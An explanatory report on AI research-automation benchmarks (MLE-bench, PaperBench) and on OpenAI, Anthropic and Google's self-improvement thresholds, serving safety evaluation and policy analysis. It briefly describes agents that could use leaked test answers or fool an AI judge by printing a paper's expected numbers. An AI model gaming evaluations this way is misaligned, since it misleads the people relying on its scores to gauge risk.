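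The rewriting test is weaker than it looks because a rewritten description can still identify the competition. The example that Chan and colleagues print no longer mentions Kaggle or the organisers, but it still asks for the "scalar coupling constant" between pairs of atoms and keeps the original file names. A model that had read about that competition could easily recognise it. The familiarity test doesn't have this problem, and together the checks make it unlikely that memory explains most of GPT-4o's medals. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold for later models. Memorisation was already a concern, because GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of data from a Kaggle competition about the passengers of the *Titanic*.

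### From 17 to 61 per cent

A full run of the benchmark takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so many developers test their agents on only part of it. Published scores may cover all 75 competitions, the 22 of low complexity, or a selection of 30 that OpenAI uses for its own models, and scores on different sets are not interchangeable.

Outside teams submit results for the first two to the public leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code repository. The entries below show how scores rose from the original study to February 2026, the date of the newest entry as of April. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that won a medal. OpenAI's recalculated score for o1-preview with AIDE differs slightly from the one in the 2024 study.

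| Date | System | Main model | Low (22) | High (15) | All (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 35.9 | 11.7 | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 48.2 | 18.7 | 22.4 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 55.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 68.2 | 22.2 | 35.1 |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| December 2025 | Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.2 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
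| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8 | 40.0 | 59.6 |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 42.2 | 61.3 |

Leeroo, whose entry is dated 7 December 2025, was the first system on this list to win medals in more than half of its attempts. On the full set, it scored more than 15 points higher than R&D-Agent did with GPT-5 in September. The two systems had identical scores on the low-complexity competitions, so the improvement came entirely from the harder ones.

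Better scaffolds account for much of the rise. Both versions of Famou-Agent run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet the second scored 16 points higher less than three months after the first. With o1-preview, R&D-Agent scored five points higher than AIDE. Famou-Agent's gain is relevant to the earlier case of an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, because its score rose by more than a third without a change of model.

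Newer systems also seem to gain more from extra time. PiEvolve, another system built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 52.0 per cent with 12 hours per competition and 61.3 per cent with 24, a gain of nine points. GPT-4o had gained three points when given four times as long.

Two entries rank above MLEvolve, but OpenAI marks both for known leaks of test answers. The higher one, Disarray, combines four models and scored 77.8 per cent. OpenAI lists four competitions in which the files given to agents contain some or all of the answers. In one of them, about requests for free pizza, a single column reveals the outcome. Four competitions out of 75 are worth at most 5.3 percentage points, so Disarray would still score about 72 per cent if it lost all four. That would be a real advance if there are no undiscovered leaks. OpenAI relies on each team to report that its agent used leaked answers, so unmarked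 scores may also depend on them.

The low-complexity set has further weaknesses. It contains the pizza competition and three others in which the best and the median entrants had almost the same score, so a tiny difference in score can decide who gets a medal. OpenAI has postponed the repairs until a second version of the benchmark because changing it now would make old and new scores incomparable.

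### OpenAI's selection of thirty

OpenAI reports its own models' results on 30 competitions, the "most interesting and diverse" of those that involve less than 50 gigabytes of data and take less than ten hours. This selection differs from the low-complexity set. OpenAI's sample problem, in which the model must give a molecule's chemical identifier from a picture, belongs to the high-complexity group.

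Progress on this selection was uneven at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking matched the slightly older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A week later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported that the coding version of GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but above GPT-5 Thinking. In March 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.4 Thinking as significantly better than the models it was compared with, which did not include GPT-5.3-Codex because of technical problems. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had overtaken GPT-5.4 Thinking, and thezvi's *GPT 5.5* gives the rise as 23 to 37 per cent.

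A rise from 23 to 37 per cent on 30 competitions is a difference of about four competitions. OpenAI warned when it presented GPT-5.2 that its confidence intervals can be too narrow for very small test sets, because they capture the variation between repeated attempts better than the variation due to the choice of problems.

GPT-5.5 scored 37 per cent on OpenAI's selection of the competitions, while systems built on older models had passed 60 per cent on the full set of 75. The most likely explanation is the scaffold, since the teams on the public leaderboard build theirs to win exactly these competitions. OpenAI's selection may also be harder than average. If the scaffold is the main cause, OpenAI's figure is a better guide to what the model can do in ordinary use, and the leaderboard to what a determined team can get out of it.

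### What a medal shows about improving a frontier model

As in RE-Bench, people choose the problem and the measure of success before the agent starts. In a Kaggle competition, they have also collected and labelled the data. Chan and colleagues point out that real AI research often lacks even a clear problem statement, and that finding suitable data and metrics is part of the job. This matters more for frontier models than for most other products, because no single metric is enough to tell whether a new language model is better than the last one.

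The models that agents train in these competitions are also small, because they have to fit on one GPU. Frontier training spreads a single model over many chips, and much of the engineering effort goes into making the chips work together, which MLE-bench does not test. Some of its competitions do involve language models. In the 2024 results, o1-preview won medals in a third of its attempts in the category for training language models, but no agent won any in the category for fine-tuning large language models. Each category has only a few competitions, so neither result is strong evidence.

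The human baseline is large but old. An agent that wins a medal today has beaten people who used the tools of 2015 or 2020 and who might do far better now. Nobody has rerun the competitions with modern entrants under the same conditions as the agents, so a medal rate of 61 per cent does not mean that an agent would win a medal in 61 per cent of new competitions.

Still, some of the skill carries over directly. A company that wants to keep abusive text out of its training data needs a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) much like the one that wins the benchmark's competition on toxic comments. The benchmark also tests how well an AI prepares large datasets, manages long training runs and finds out why a model performs badly, all of which are everyday work in a frontier laboratory.

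Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model able to solve "a large fraction" of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. They did not specify the fraction, but the systems of December 2025 arguably reached it. Those systems relied on scaffolds that people had built for this kind of contest, so their medals are weaker evidence that they can do open-ended work.

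MLE-bench comes closest to the earlier case of a model that trains a much weaker one without help. That case falls short of the red line but could serve as an early-warning threshold. People supply the problem and the computer, and an agent that wins a medal has done all the work from the raw files to the final predictions. In October 2024 the best agent reached medal standard in one attempt in six, and by the end of 2025 the best systems reached it in more than half.

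## Replicating published papers in PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Replication is stricter than a Kaggle competition, where entrants can use any method that produces good predictions, because the agent has to use the paper's method and reach the paper's result. A system that builds its own successor would need the same skill, since most of the methods in any new model come from earlier work.

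### The task

The agent receives the paper, some clarifications from its authors, and a computer with one Nvidia A10 GPU, the chip used in MLE-bench. It has to write all the code for the paper's main experiments and a single script that runs everything. It may browse the internet, but it may not look at the authors' own code or anyone else's replication. The researchers searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and gave a zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used them. They estimate that replicating each paper would take an expert at least several days.

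When the agent finishes, the testers copy its files to a fresh machine and run the script there. Only results from this run count, so an agent gets no credit for a results file it filled in beforehand.

The researchers chose papers that conference reviewers had singled out, on topics that include language models, reinforcement learning and robustness. They excluded any paper that needed training across several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They also excluded papers whose authors seemed unlikely to be free to collaborate, for instance because they worked at commercial laboratories. They then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. The selected papers are a fair sample of modern academic research, but they include none of the large-scale training that frontier companies do.

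### From 8,316 criteria to one score

Two research engineers drafted a marking scheme for each paper and revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. The agent never sees the scheme. It has the shape of a tree: the trunk is the whole paper, the branches are its main contributions, and each branch divides until it reaches criteria so narrow that an expert could check one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these pass-or-fail criteria in total, in three types:

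| Type | What has to be true | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement something correctly | 3,674 |
| Execution | The script ran a particular experiment | 4,076 |
| Result match | The output agrees with a particular finding in the paper | 566 |

Every item in the tree has a weight for its importance relative to its neighbours. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores of the items below it, and the score of the whole tree is the replication score. Suppose a paper proposes a new rule for training image classifiers and reports that the rule beats an older one.

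| Branch | Criterion | Type | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (weight 3) | The code contains the new rule | Code | 3 | Pass |
| | The code uses the paper's settings | Code | 1 | Fail |
| Comparison (weight 2) | The code contains the older rule | Code | 1 | Pass |
| | The script trained and tested both | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| | The new rule was more accurate | Result | 2 | Fail |

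The method branch scores 3/4, or 75 per cent, and the comparison branch scores 2/4, or 50 per cent. The replication score is

(3 × 75 + 2 × 50) / 5 = 65 per cent

The agent gets 65 per cent although its results did not show the paper's main finding. If it had never run anything, the comparison branch would have scored 25 per cent and the whole submission 55. The researchers included partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. As a result, readers can infer very little from a middling score about whether an agent reproduced anything.

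A perfect agent would be hard to recognise, because few people could get full marks on PaperBench. Even the original authors' published code would not earn them, since it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

### How accurate is the AI judge?

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission by hand, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the judge. For each criterion, the judge reads the paper, the criterion and the most relevant files in the submission, and marks the criterion as pass or fail. This costs about $66 per submission.

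To check the judge, the researchers marked partial replications of five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with the judge's. They report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that the researchers also passed) and recall (the share of the researchers' passes that the judge also passed).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing, and its grades matched the experts' on 83 per cent of criteria. Over hundreds of criteria, many of its errors should cancel out if wrong passes are about as common as wrong fails.

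The judge was least accurate on code, where agents earn nearly all their points. Its F1 was 0.72 on code, 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on results. The judge passed Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weakest agents, on only 5 per cent of the code criteria, so it cannot be passing missing code very often. It may still pass too much code that looks right but is wrong, which a stronger model is more likely to produce.

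The judge also has not been tested against an agent that tries to fool it. When it checks a result, it receives the output of the final run but not the source code, so a program that just printed the paper's numbers during that run might pass. The researchers say they cannot yet rule out loopholes and would like others to test judges with submissions designed to mislead them.

### The scores of April 2025

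Starace and colleagues tested six models on all 20 papers, three times each, with a 12-hour limit per attempt. Their basic scaffold let a model end an attempt before the limit, and most models stopped far too early. A second scaffold removed that option and told the model to take one small step at a time. The scores below are percentages.

| Model | Free to stop early? | Replication score | Code | Execution | Results |
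|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1 | Yes | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 6.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o1 | No | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o3-mini | No | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

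Changing the scaffold nearly doubled o1's score and moved it ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score fell. The researchers suspect that the new instructions suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude would have come out ahead if the only change had been to remove its option to stop. They present all the scores as a starting point, not as the models' upper limit.

Scores varied a lot between papers and between attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 41 per cent on its best paper and 5 per cent on its worst. On one paper, o3-mini scored 68, 54 and 14 per cent in three attempts with the same scaffold.

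### Writing code and reproducing results

No model in the table matched even 1 per cent of the results, and the replication scores of 2025 come almost entirely from writing code. GPT-4o earned virtually nothing for execution or results, and its 7.7 per cent on code became 4.1 per cent overall. Code therefore seems to carry about half of the total weight, so an agent that wrote all the code correctly but ran none of it might score around 50 per cent.

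The researchers also released a cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge marks only the code and nobody runs it. On this version o1 scored 43.4 per cent, against 24.4 per cent on the full benchmark. It met almost the same share of the code criteria in the full benchmark, 43.3 per cent, but its overall score was lower because it met only 4.5 per cent of the execution criteria and matched no results.

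In principle there should be no such gap. If all the code for an experiment were really correct, it would run and produce the paper's result. One explanation is that the judge passes code that contains mistakes. Another is that an experiment needs all of its parts. Suppose that a result depends on five pieces of code and that an agent gets each one right 43 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five are right is

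0.43^5 ≈ 1.5 per cent

If each piece were 72 per cent reliable, the chance would be 19 per cent. Real errors are not independent, but the arithmetic shows why results can stay near zero while code improves, and why they might then rise quickly.

The agents also seem to have run very little. Starace and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for the final run, but the agents' scripts took five and a half minutes on average. Some scripts will have crashed, and others can only have covered a small part of the paper, because training and comparing several models usually takes much longer.

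The hard part of PaperBench is getting code that the agent has written from a description to give the right answer. Running research code that already works is a smaller obstacle. In CORE-Bench, an earlier benchmark, agents receive the original code and must use it to reproduce the published results. *RECLAIM* (2026), a newer benchmark on reproducing machine-learning papers, describes CORE-Bench as effectively saturated, meaning recent models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

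A training method that looks right but has never run successfully does not improve an AI system, and somebody has to find out why it fails. If an expert does this, they are providing the kind of assistance the Beijing clause refers to. The code-only score is therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to the red line. It is also a poor guide to the full score, since the correlation between the two across papers was only 0.48 for o1.

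### Eight people, four papers

For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were pursuing doctorates in machine learning at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. They collected three independent attempts at each of four papers and matched people to the papers they felt most confident about. The participants worked part-time over four weeks and recorded their hours, including time when experiments ran unattended. After the first week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued.

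The best attempt on one of the papers ended at 24 hours. The best attempts on the other three averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6 per cent on the same three papers in the scaffold that kept it from stopping early.

The researchers gave o1 36 hours for this comparison and marked its work at several points. It led at first because it wrote a lot of code within an hour, while the people were probably still reading. Its score then mostly levelled off. The people's scores rose slowly at first but kept rising, and they were ahead after 24 hours. Across all 20 papers, o1 averaged 26.0 per cent with 36 hours and 24.4 per cent with 12, so tripling the time added only 1.6 points. RE-Bench's original study also found agents ahead early and people ahead later.

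The people's advantage was largest in the work that agents hardly managed at all.

| | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |
| o1 with 36 hours, all papers | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |

But people with years of training, 48 hours of working time and papers of their own choosing matched less than 10% of the results by weight. This makes o1's figure less damning and means that much of the gap between code and results comes from the difficulty of replication itself rather than a weakness specific to AI.

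The comparison has several faults, and they do not all favour the same side. The human score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average of three. This favours the people, but not by enough to explain their lead. Taking the best of o1's three 12-hour attempts at each of the 20 papers would raise its average from 24.4 to about 29.8 per cent, whereas the people led by almost 15 points. The people could also think about the problem between sessions without recording the time, but their 48 hours included time when nobody was at the keyboard.

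Three papers are too few to support a general claim about experts and agents. o1's average ranged from 10 per cent on one paper to 47 per cent on another, so a different choice of three could have produced a much wider or narrower gap. The order of the two curves is more believable than the distance between them, particularly since results on a different benchmark had shown the same order.

Participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The 41.4 per cent is therefore a score for people working with AI, and people on their own might have done worse, perhaps much worse on code. This prevents a fair comparison of o1 and doctoral students as engineers, but it matters much less for the red line. An AI system that needs no assistance should do about as well alone as it does with a capable person in charge, and in early 2025 the person still made a large difference.

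### Scores since April 2025

On the full test, a single 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, excluding grading. Many teams have therefore used smaller versions, so their scores are not directly comparable. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, used only part of the code-only version and stopped the basic agents after one hour because Starace and colleagues had seen little progress after that.

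Progress on the full benchmark was slow at first. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 24 per cent and o3 scored 18 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the older o1. o3 was nevertheless better than o1 at many other programming tasks. The models had no internet access in these tests because information about the papers is online.

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) introduced a scaffold called AiScientist and tested it on all 20 papers. It averaged 30.5 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash and 33.7 per cent with GLM-5. With the two simple scaffolds from the original study, the same models scored between 19 and 23 per cent. AiScientist therefore raised scores by about ten points, while the change from the models of early 2025 to these two raised them little or not at all. Neither model was among the strongest of 2026,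 so a top model in the same scaffold could well score higher. The 33.7 per cent is not comparable with the human score of 41.4 per cent, which covers only three papers.

LLM Stats, a leaderboard that collects published scores, lists a much higher *PaperBench* score of 63.5 per cent for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is unclear from the page whether this score is for the full benchmark or the code-only version. On the full benchmark, it would be nearly double AiScientist's best score. If code carries about half of the weight, the model would also have needed some credit for running experiments, matching results, or both. On the code-only version, the score would be 20 points above o1's and below the 72 per cent that people achieved on code. Until the version is known, the score is not evidence that agents can now replicate papers.

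By November 2025 OpenAI had moved to a subset of ten papers, each of which needs less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. Scores on this subset belong in a separate series, because dropping half of the papers can shift the average in either direction. The cards from the end of 2025 give the following order:

| Date | Model | Result on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Above GPT-5.1; OpenAI's highest score so far |
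| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | One percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Above both; a new highest score |

OpenAI ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex at "Extra High" reasoning effort, but GPT-5.2 Thinking at the ordinary high level. Even under identical conditions, a one-point difference on ten papers would mean little, because scores vary so much between attempts. The order does show that replication was still improving at the end of 2025, at least among models built for programming. On MLE-bench, however, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the two benchmarks measure at least partly different abilities.

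### Known results and new improvements

An agent that replicates a published paper knows from the start that the method works. If its results differ from the paper's, the likely cause is a mistake in its own code, and it can keep looking until it finds one. A researcher whose new idea fails cannot tell as easily whether the code or the idea is at fault. The paper's authors have also already discarded the ideas that failed, so the agent does not have to search for one that works.

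Other benchmarks remove some of this help. *NatureBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can match the best published results from Nature-family journals, describes one such benchmark, FIRE-Bench. Agents in FIRE-Bench receive only a broad question and have to rediscover what a machine-learning paper found. This tests more of a researcher's judgement, although somebody has still chosen a question known to have a good answer.

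*RECLAIM* draws a contrast with benchmarks that reward any high-scoring solution, as RE-Bench does. Those benchmarks don't test whether an agent can follow a prescribed method and reproduce its reported result. PaperBench does, but this means the agent is given the method. In RE-Bench the agent can choose its own method, but it is given the goal and usually a way to measure progress. A person improving a frontier model must work much of the time without being given a method, a goal or a way to measure progress.

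Starace and colleagues think a model with a high score would have some real capacity for open-ended research, and they worry more about models that could also refine what they replicate. The worry is reasonable, but a high score would be only weak evidence that a model could make such refinements. Many people in machine learning can follow a difficult paper and rebuild its experiments, but far fewer regularly have ideas worth publishing.

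An AI system could, however, cross the red line without discovering anything new. The line's second sentence covers new systems of "similar or greater abilities", so an agent that could reliably turn a full description of its own training into a working model would cross it. Replication is close to the exact skill this requires. PaperBench tests that skill only at a small scale, because companies rarely publish complete recipes for their frontier models and the benchmark's selection rules exclude any experiment too large for one machine.

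## Developers' own assessments of AI research autonomy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a safety policy with capability thresholds for AI research, and each company decides for itself whether a model has reached them. To decide, the companies use public benchmarks as well as evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as tests on private code, staff opinions and the pace of the company's own research. The policies also state, sometimes in numbers, what each company would count as AI that improves AI, which the Beijing signatories left vague.

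### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* made AI self-improvement one of three areas the company tracks most closely. The other two are biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. Each area has two thresholds, called High and Critical.

A model reaches the High level in self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. The baseline is the same researchers in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with stronger security controls.

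A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can fully automate AI research, and either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

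The lagging indicator is slow to confirm that the threshold has been met. If "several months" means three, a company producing a new generation every four weeks would be about three generations further on before it had confirmation. To halt earlier, the company would have to rely on the leading indicator, but OpenAI gives no test or score for "superhuman".

Before April 2025, OpenAI had a single category, Model Autonomy, that covered both halves of the Beijing clause, self-improvement and autonomous replication. It then made self-improvement a tracked category and moved autonomous replication to a list of topics for further research, because it thought the possible routes from replication to serious harm were not yet well enough understood. OpenAI therefore has a threshold and a halt rule for self-improvement but neither for replication.

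### Anthropic's thresholds from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research that a model would reach if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company remotely, or if it could bring about a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". In March 2025, the company split these criteria into separate thresholds, called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

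The definitions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) put a number on "dramatic". Effective scaling combines three kinds of growth: more computation, more efficient algorithms, and better techniques applied after the main training run. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 these had multiplied by about 4.2, 2.8 and 3 a year:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

A model reaches Anthropic's AI R&D-5 threshold if one year brings as much progress as two average years did. Anthropic estimates that effective training compute grew by a factor of 35 in an average year, so the threshold means a factor of 35², or roughly 1,000. That figure is uncertain because the 35 includes a factor of 3 for post-training improvements, which Anthropic describes as an informal estimate.

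AI R&D-4 required security strong enough to stop thieves not backed by a state. It also required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" setting out the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and how the company had dealt with them. AI R&D-5 required at least enough security to stop state-backed thieves.

Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest of the three companies' rules to the Beijing rule on the burden of proof. The company had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else treat the model as having passed it. Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This works well for weak models, but the company needs a different argument once a model can do such tasks.

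Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 has one threshold for automated research, which concerns AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. As a working test, Anthropic asked whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The new version drops the earlier threshold based on the work of an entry-level researcher. A new sabotage threshold covers some of the same danger, since it applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that have a moderate capacity to act alone.

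The rewrite also weakened the consequences of crossing a threshold. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow those recommendations if others do not. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

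Readers soon noticed that "two years in one" was ambiguous. It could refer to the progress of AI or to the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic (2026) confirmed that it meant progress. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had two conditions, either of which is enough:

- Its models could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
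- AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The doubled pace must be measured against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. The trend must also look likely to lead to still faster progress.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling productivity. Suppose, as an illustration, that progress grows with the square root of research effort, because experiments also need chips and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling everyone's productivity would then speed up progress by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and productivity would have to quadruple to double it. Anthropic's staff could therefore become two or even three times as productive without the company reaching its threshold.

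### Google's acceleration and automation levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches Acceleration Level 1 when developers have used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches Automation Level 1 when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

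"Any team" could mean that the model must be able to replace at least one team or every team. A small group that tunes existing code might be replaceable years before a group that designs new kinds of model. The acceleration level has no numerical threshold, and it depends on what has happened at the company, not on what the model could do. A highly capable model that Google did not use would not meet it.

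Neither level requires Google to stop developing the model, but Google would have to put safeguards in place before releasing it or using it internally on a large scale. For the automation level, Google recommends a high grade of security, which it says the entire field would have to adopt. Google's revised *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 kept both definitions.

### Where these thresholds and the red line come apart

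| Threshold | What it takes | Speed or cost test | Does meeting it cross the red line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Help every researcher as much as a good engineer would | None | No, people still direct the work |
| OpenAI Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research scientist | None | Very probably |
| OpenAI Critical, lagging indicator | Faster model generations, for months | Five times the 2024 pace | Not necessarily |
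| Anthropic AI R&D-4 (2025) | Replace an entry-level researcher | None | No, senior staff still direct the work |
| Anthropic AI R&D-5 (2025) | Faster effective scaling | Twice the usual pace | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic 2026, staff condition | Replace all research staff | Up to about five times the cost | Very probably |
| Anthropic 2026, progress condition | Faster AI progress | Twice the usual pace | Not necessarily |
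| Google Automation Level 1 | Replace a research team | Comparable cost | Depends on the team |
| Google Acceleration Level 1 | Have sped up AI progress | "Substantially" | Not necessarily |

On the strict reading of the Beijing clause, a system crosses the red line if it can create a system of similar ability without assistance, even if this takes three years and costs ten times as much as a human team. Such a system would meet none of the speed tests, and it would cost too much to meet Google's automation level or Anthropic's staff condition. Few people would call it superhuman. A company could therefore follow its own policy fully and never have to announce the system.

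The opposite case looks closer to the current trend. In it, a few hundred researchers direct thousands of agents, choose the questions, throw out the bad results and decide what goes into the next model, and new generations arrive five times as fast as in 2024. This would meet OpenAI's lagging indicator, and probably Anthropic's progress condition and Google's acceleration level. It would not cross the red line, because the researchers supply expert assistance throughout.

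The rules differ because they have different purposes. The companies mainly worry that dangerous abilities could appear faster than safety work can handle them, and speed is the right measure for that worry. They might fairly add that a slow, expensive system isn't dangerous yet, but the cost of running a given level of AI tends to fall, and a company that tracked only its pace of progress would be late to notice that AI was improving AI without human help.

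None of the thresholds covers human approval, presumably because each company assumes that it will be the one giving it. On the lenient reading of the clause, a system crosses the line only if it needs neither approval nor assistance, so the thresholds cover at most one of the two conditions.

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold are both lower than the red line, because a model that can't do the work of a junior researcher can't do the work of everybody who builds a frontier model. If a company is right that its model falls short of its threshold, the model also falls short of the red line. The speed thresholds don't support the same inference, because a system could work without human help but be too slow to double the pace of progress.

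### The verdicts up to the end of 2025

| Date | Model | Verdict on AI research | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | "Low" for model autonomy, on the old scale | OpenAI's code-change test and other coding tests |
| April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | High not reached | Code-change test, interview questions, public benchmarks |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | AI R&D-4 not crossed | Anthropic's task suite and the views of its staff |
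| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Acceleration: "Likely no" | RE-Bench |
| August to December 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 | High not reached | Code-change test, public benchmarks |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Neither level reached | RE-Bench, well below the alert threshold |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AI R&D-4 not crossed, but harder to rule out | Task suite and staff survey |

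No developer in the table found that a model had reached a threshold for AI research. The o1 assessment is hard to compare with the others because its category, Model Autonomy, also covered replication. In *claude opus 4.5 system card*, the blogger dave-engineer (2025) quotes Anthropic's determination for Claude Opus 4.5 and points out that Anthropic follows it with a qualification beginning "However".

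The conclusions about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models matter most for the red line because they concern the two low thresholds.

### OpenAI's test on its own code changes

In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) describes a test built from its employees' real pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting. The test is meant to measure progress towards automating the job of an OpenAI research engineer.

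The testers restore the company's code to its state just before the change. They give the agent a written description of what is needed, and the agent edits the files using a command line and Python. The testers then run tests that the agent has never seen, and it succeeds only if the new code passes every test for that task.

o3 succeeded on 44 per cent of the tasks and o4-mini on 39 per cent. OpenAI had recently repaired some incorrect grading, which it thought might have cost older models between one and five percentage points. It gave the agents no internet access, to keep its private code from leaking out.

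Contamination is less of a concern here than on public benchmarks because the code is private, and the tasks are real work. But a person has already decided what to change and described it clearly, which is the larger part of the job on many projects. The hidden tests also don't measure whether the code is well written and easy to maintain.

In one of several other OpenAI tests, both models came close to a perfect score on 18 coding questions from the company's interviews for research engineers. OpenAI gave this result little weight because interview questions take about an hour, while real research projects take from a month to more than a year. It concluded that the models could competently complete well-specified coding tasks but did poorly on tests closer to real or open-ended work, and so lacked the abilities required for a High rating.

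That conclusion has the same gap as Google DeepMind's inference from RE-Bench, since High is about help to people and the code-change test measures solo work. Suppose that an engineer needs 60 minutes to write a change and 15 minutes to check one written by an agent, and that the agent gets 44 per cent right. If the engineer always tries the agent first and rewrites its failures from scratch, the average time per change is

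15 + 0.56 × 60 ≈ 49 minutes

which makes the engineer about 1.2 times as fast. If checking takes only five minutes, the average falls to about 39 minutes and the engineer is more than 1.5 times as fast. The same 44 per cent is compatible with a modest gain and with a large one, and OpenAI doesn't name a score that would have counted as High.

The result is clearer for the red line, because an agent that failed more than half of these tasks, even when given an explicit goal, could not have built a successor to o3 by itself.

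### Anthropic's research tasks and staff surveys

Anthropic based its verdicts of 2025 on two kinds of evidence, a suite of AI research tasks and surveys of its own staff.

A survey is a reasonable way to assess AI R&D-4 because the threshold concerns a particular job at a particular company. The people who do that job, or supervise those who do, are a better source than any benchmark on which parts of it a model still can't handle. They know about the half-finished projects and vague requests that no test designer would include.

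The respondents work for the company whose product they are judging, which could bias their answers. They may also disagree about what an entry-level researcher does, and the job changes as AI takes over its routine parts. If junior staff now spend their days supervising agents, a model could automate all the work they did in 2024 without automating their current job.

The most striking result in the task suite came from speeding up a program that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's models made it run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

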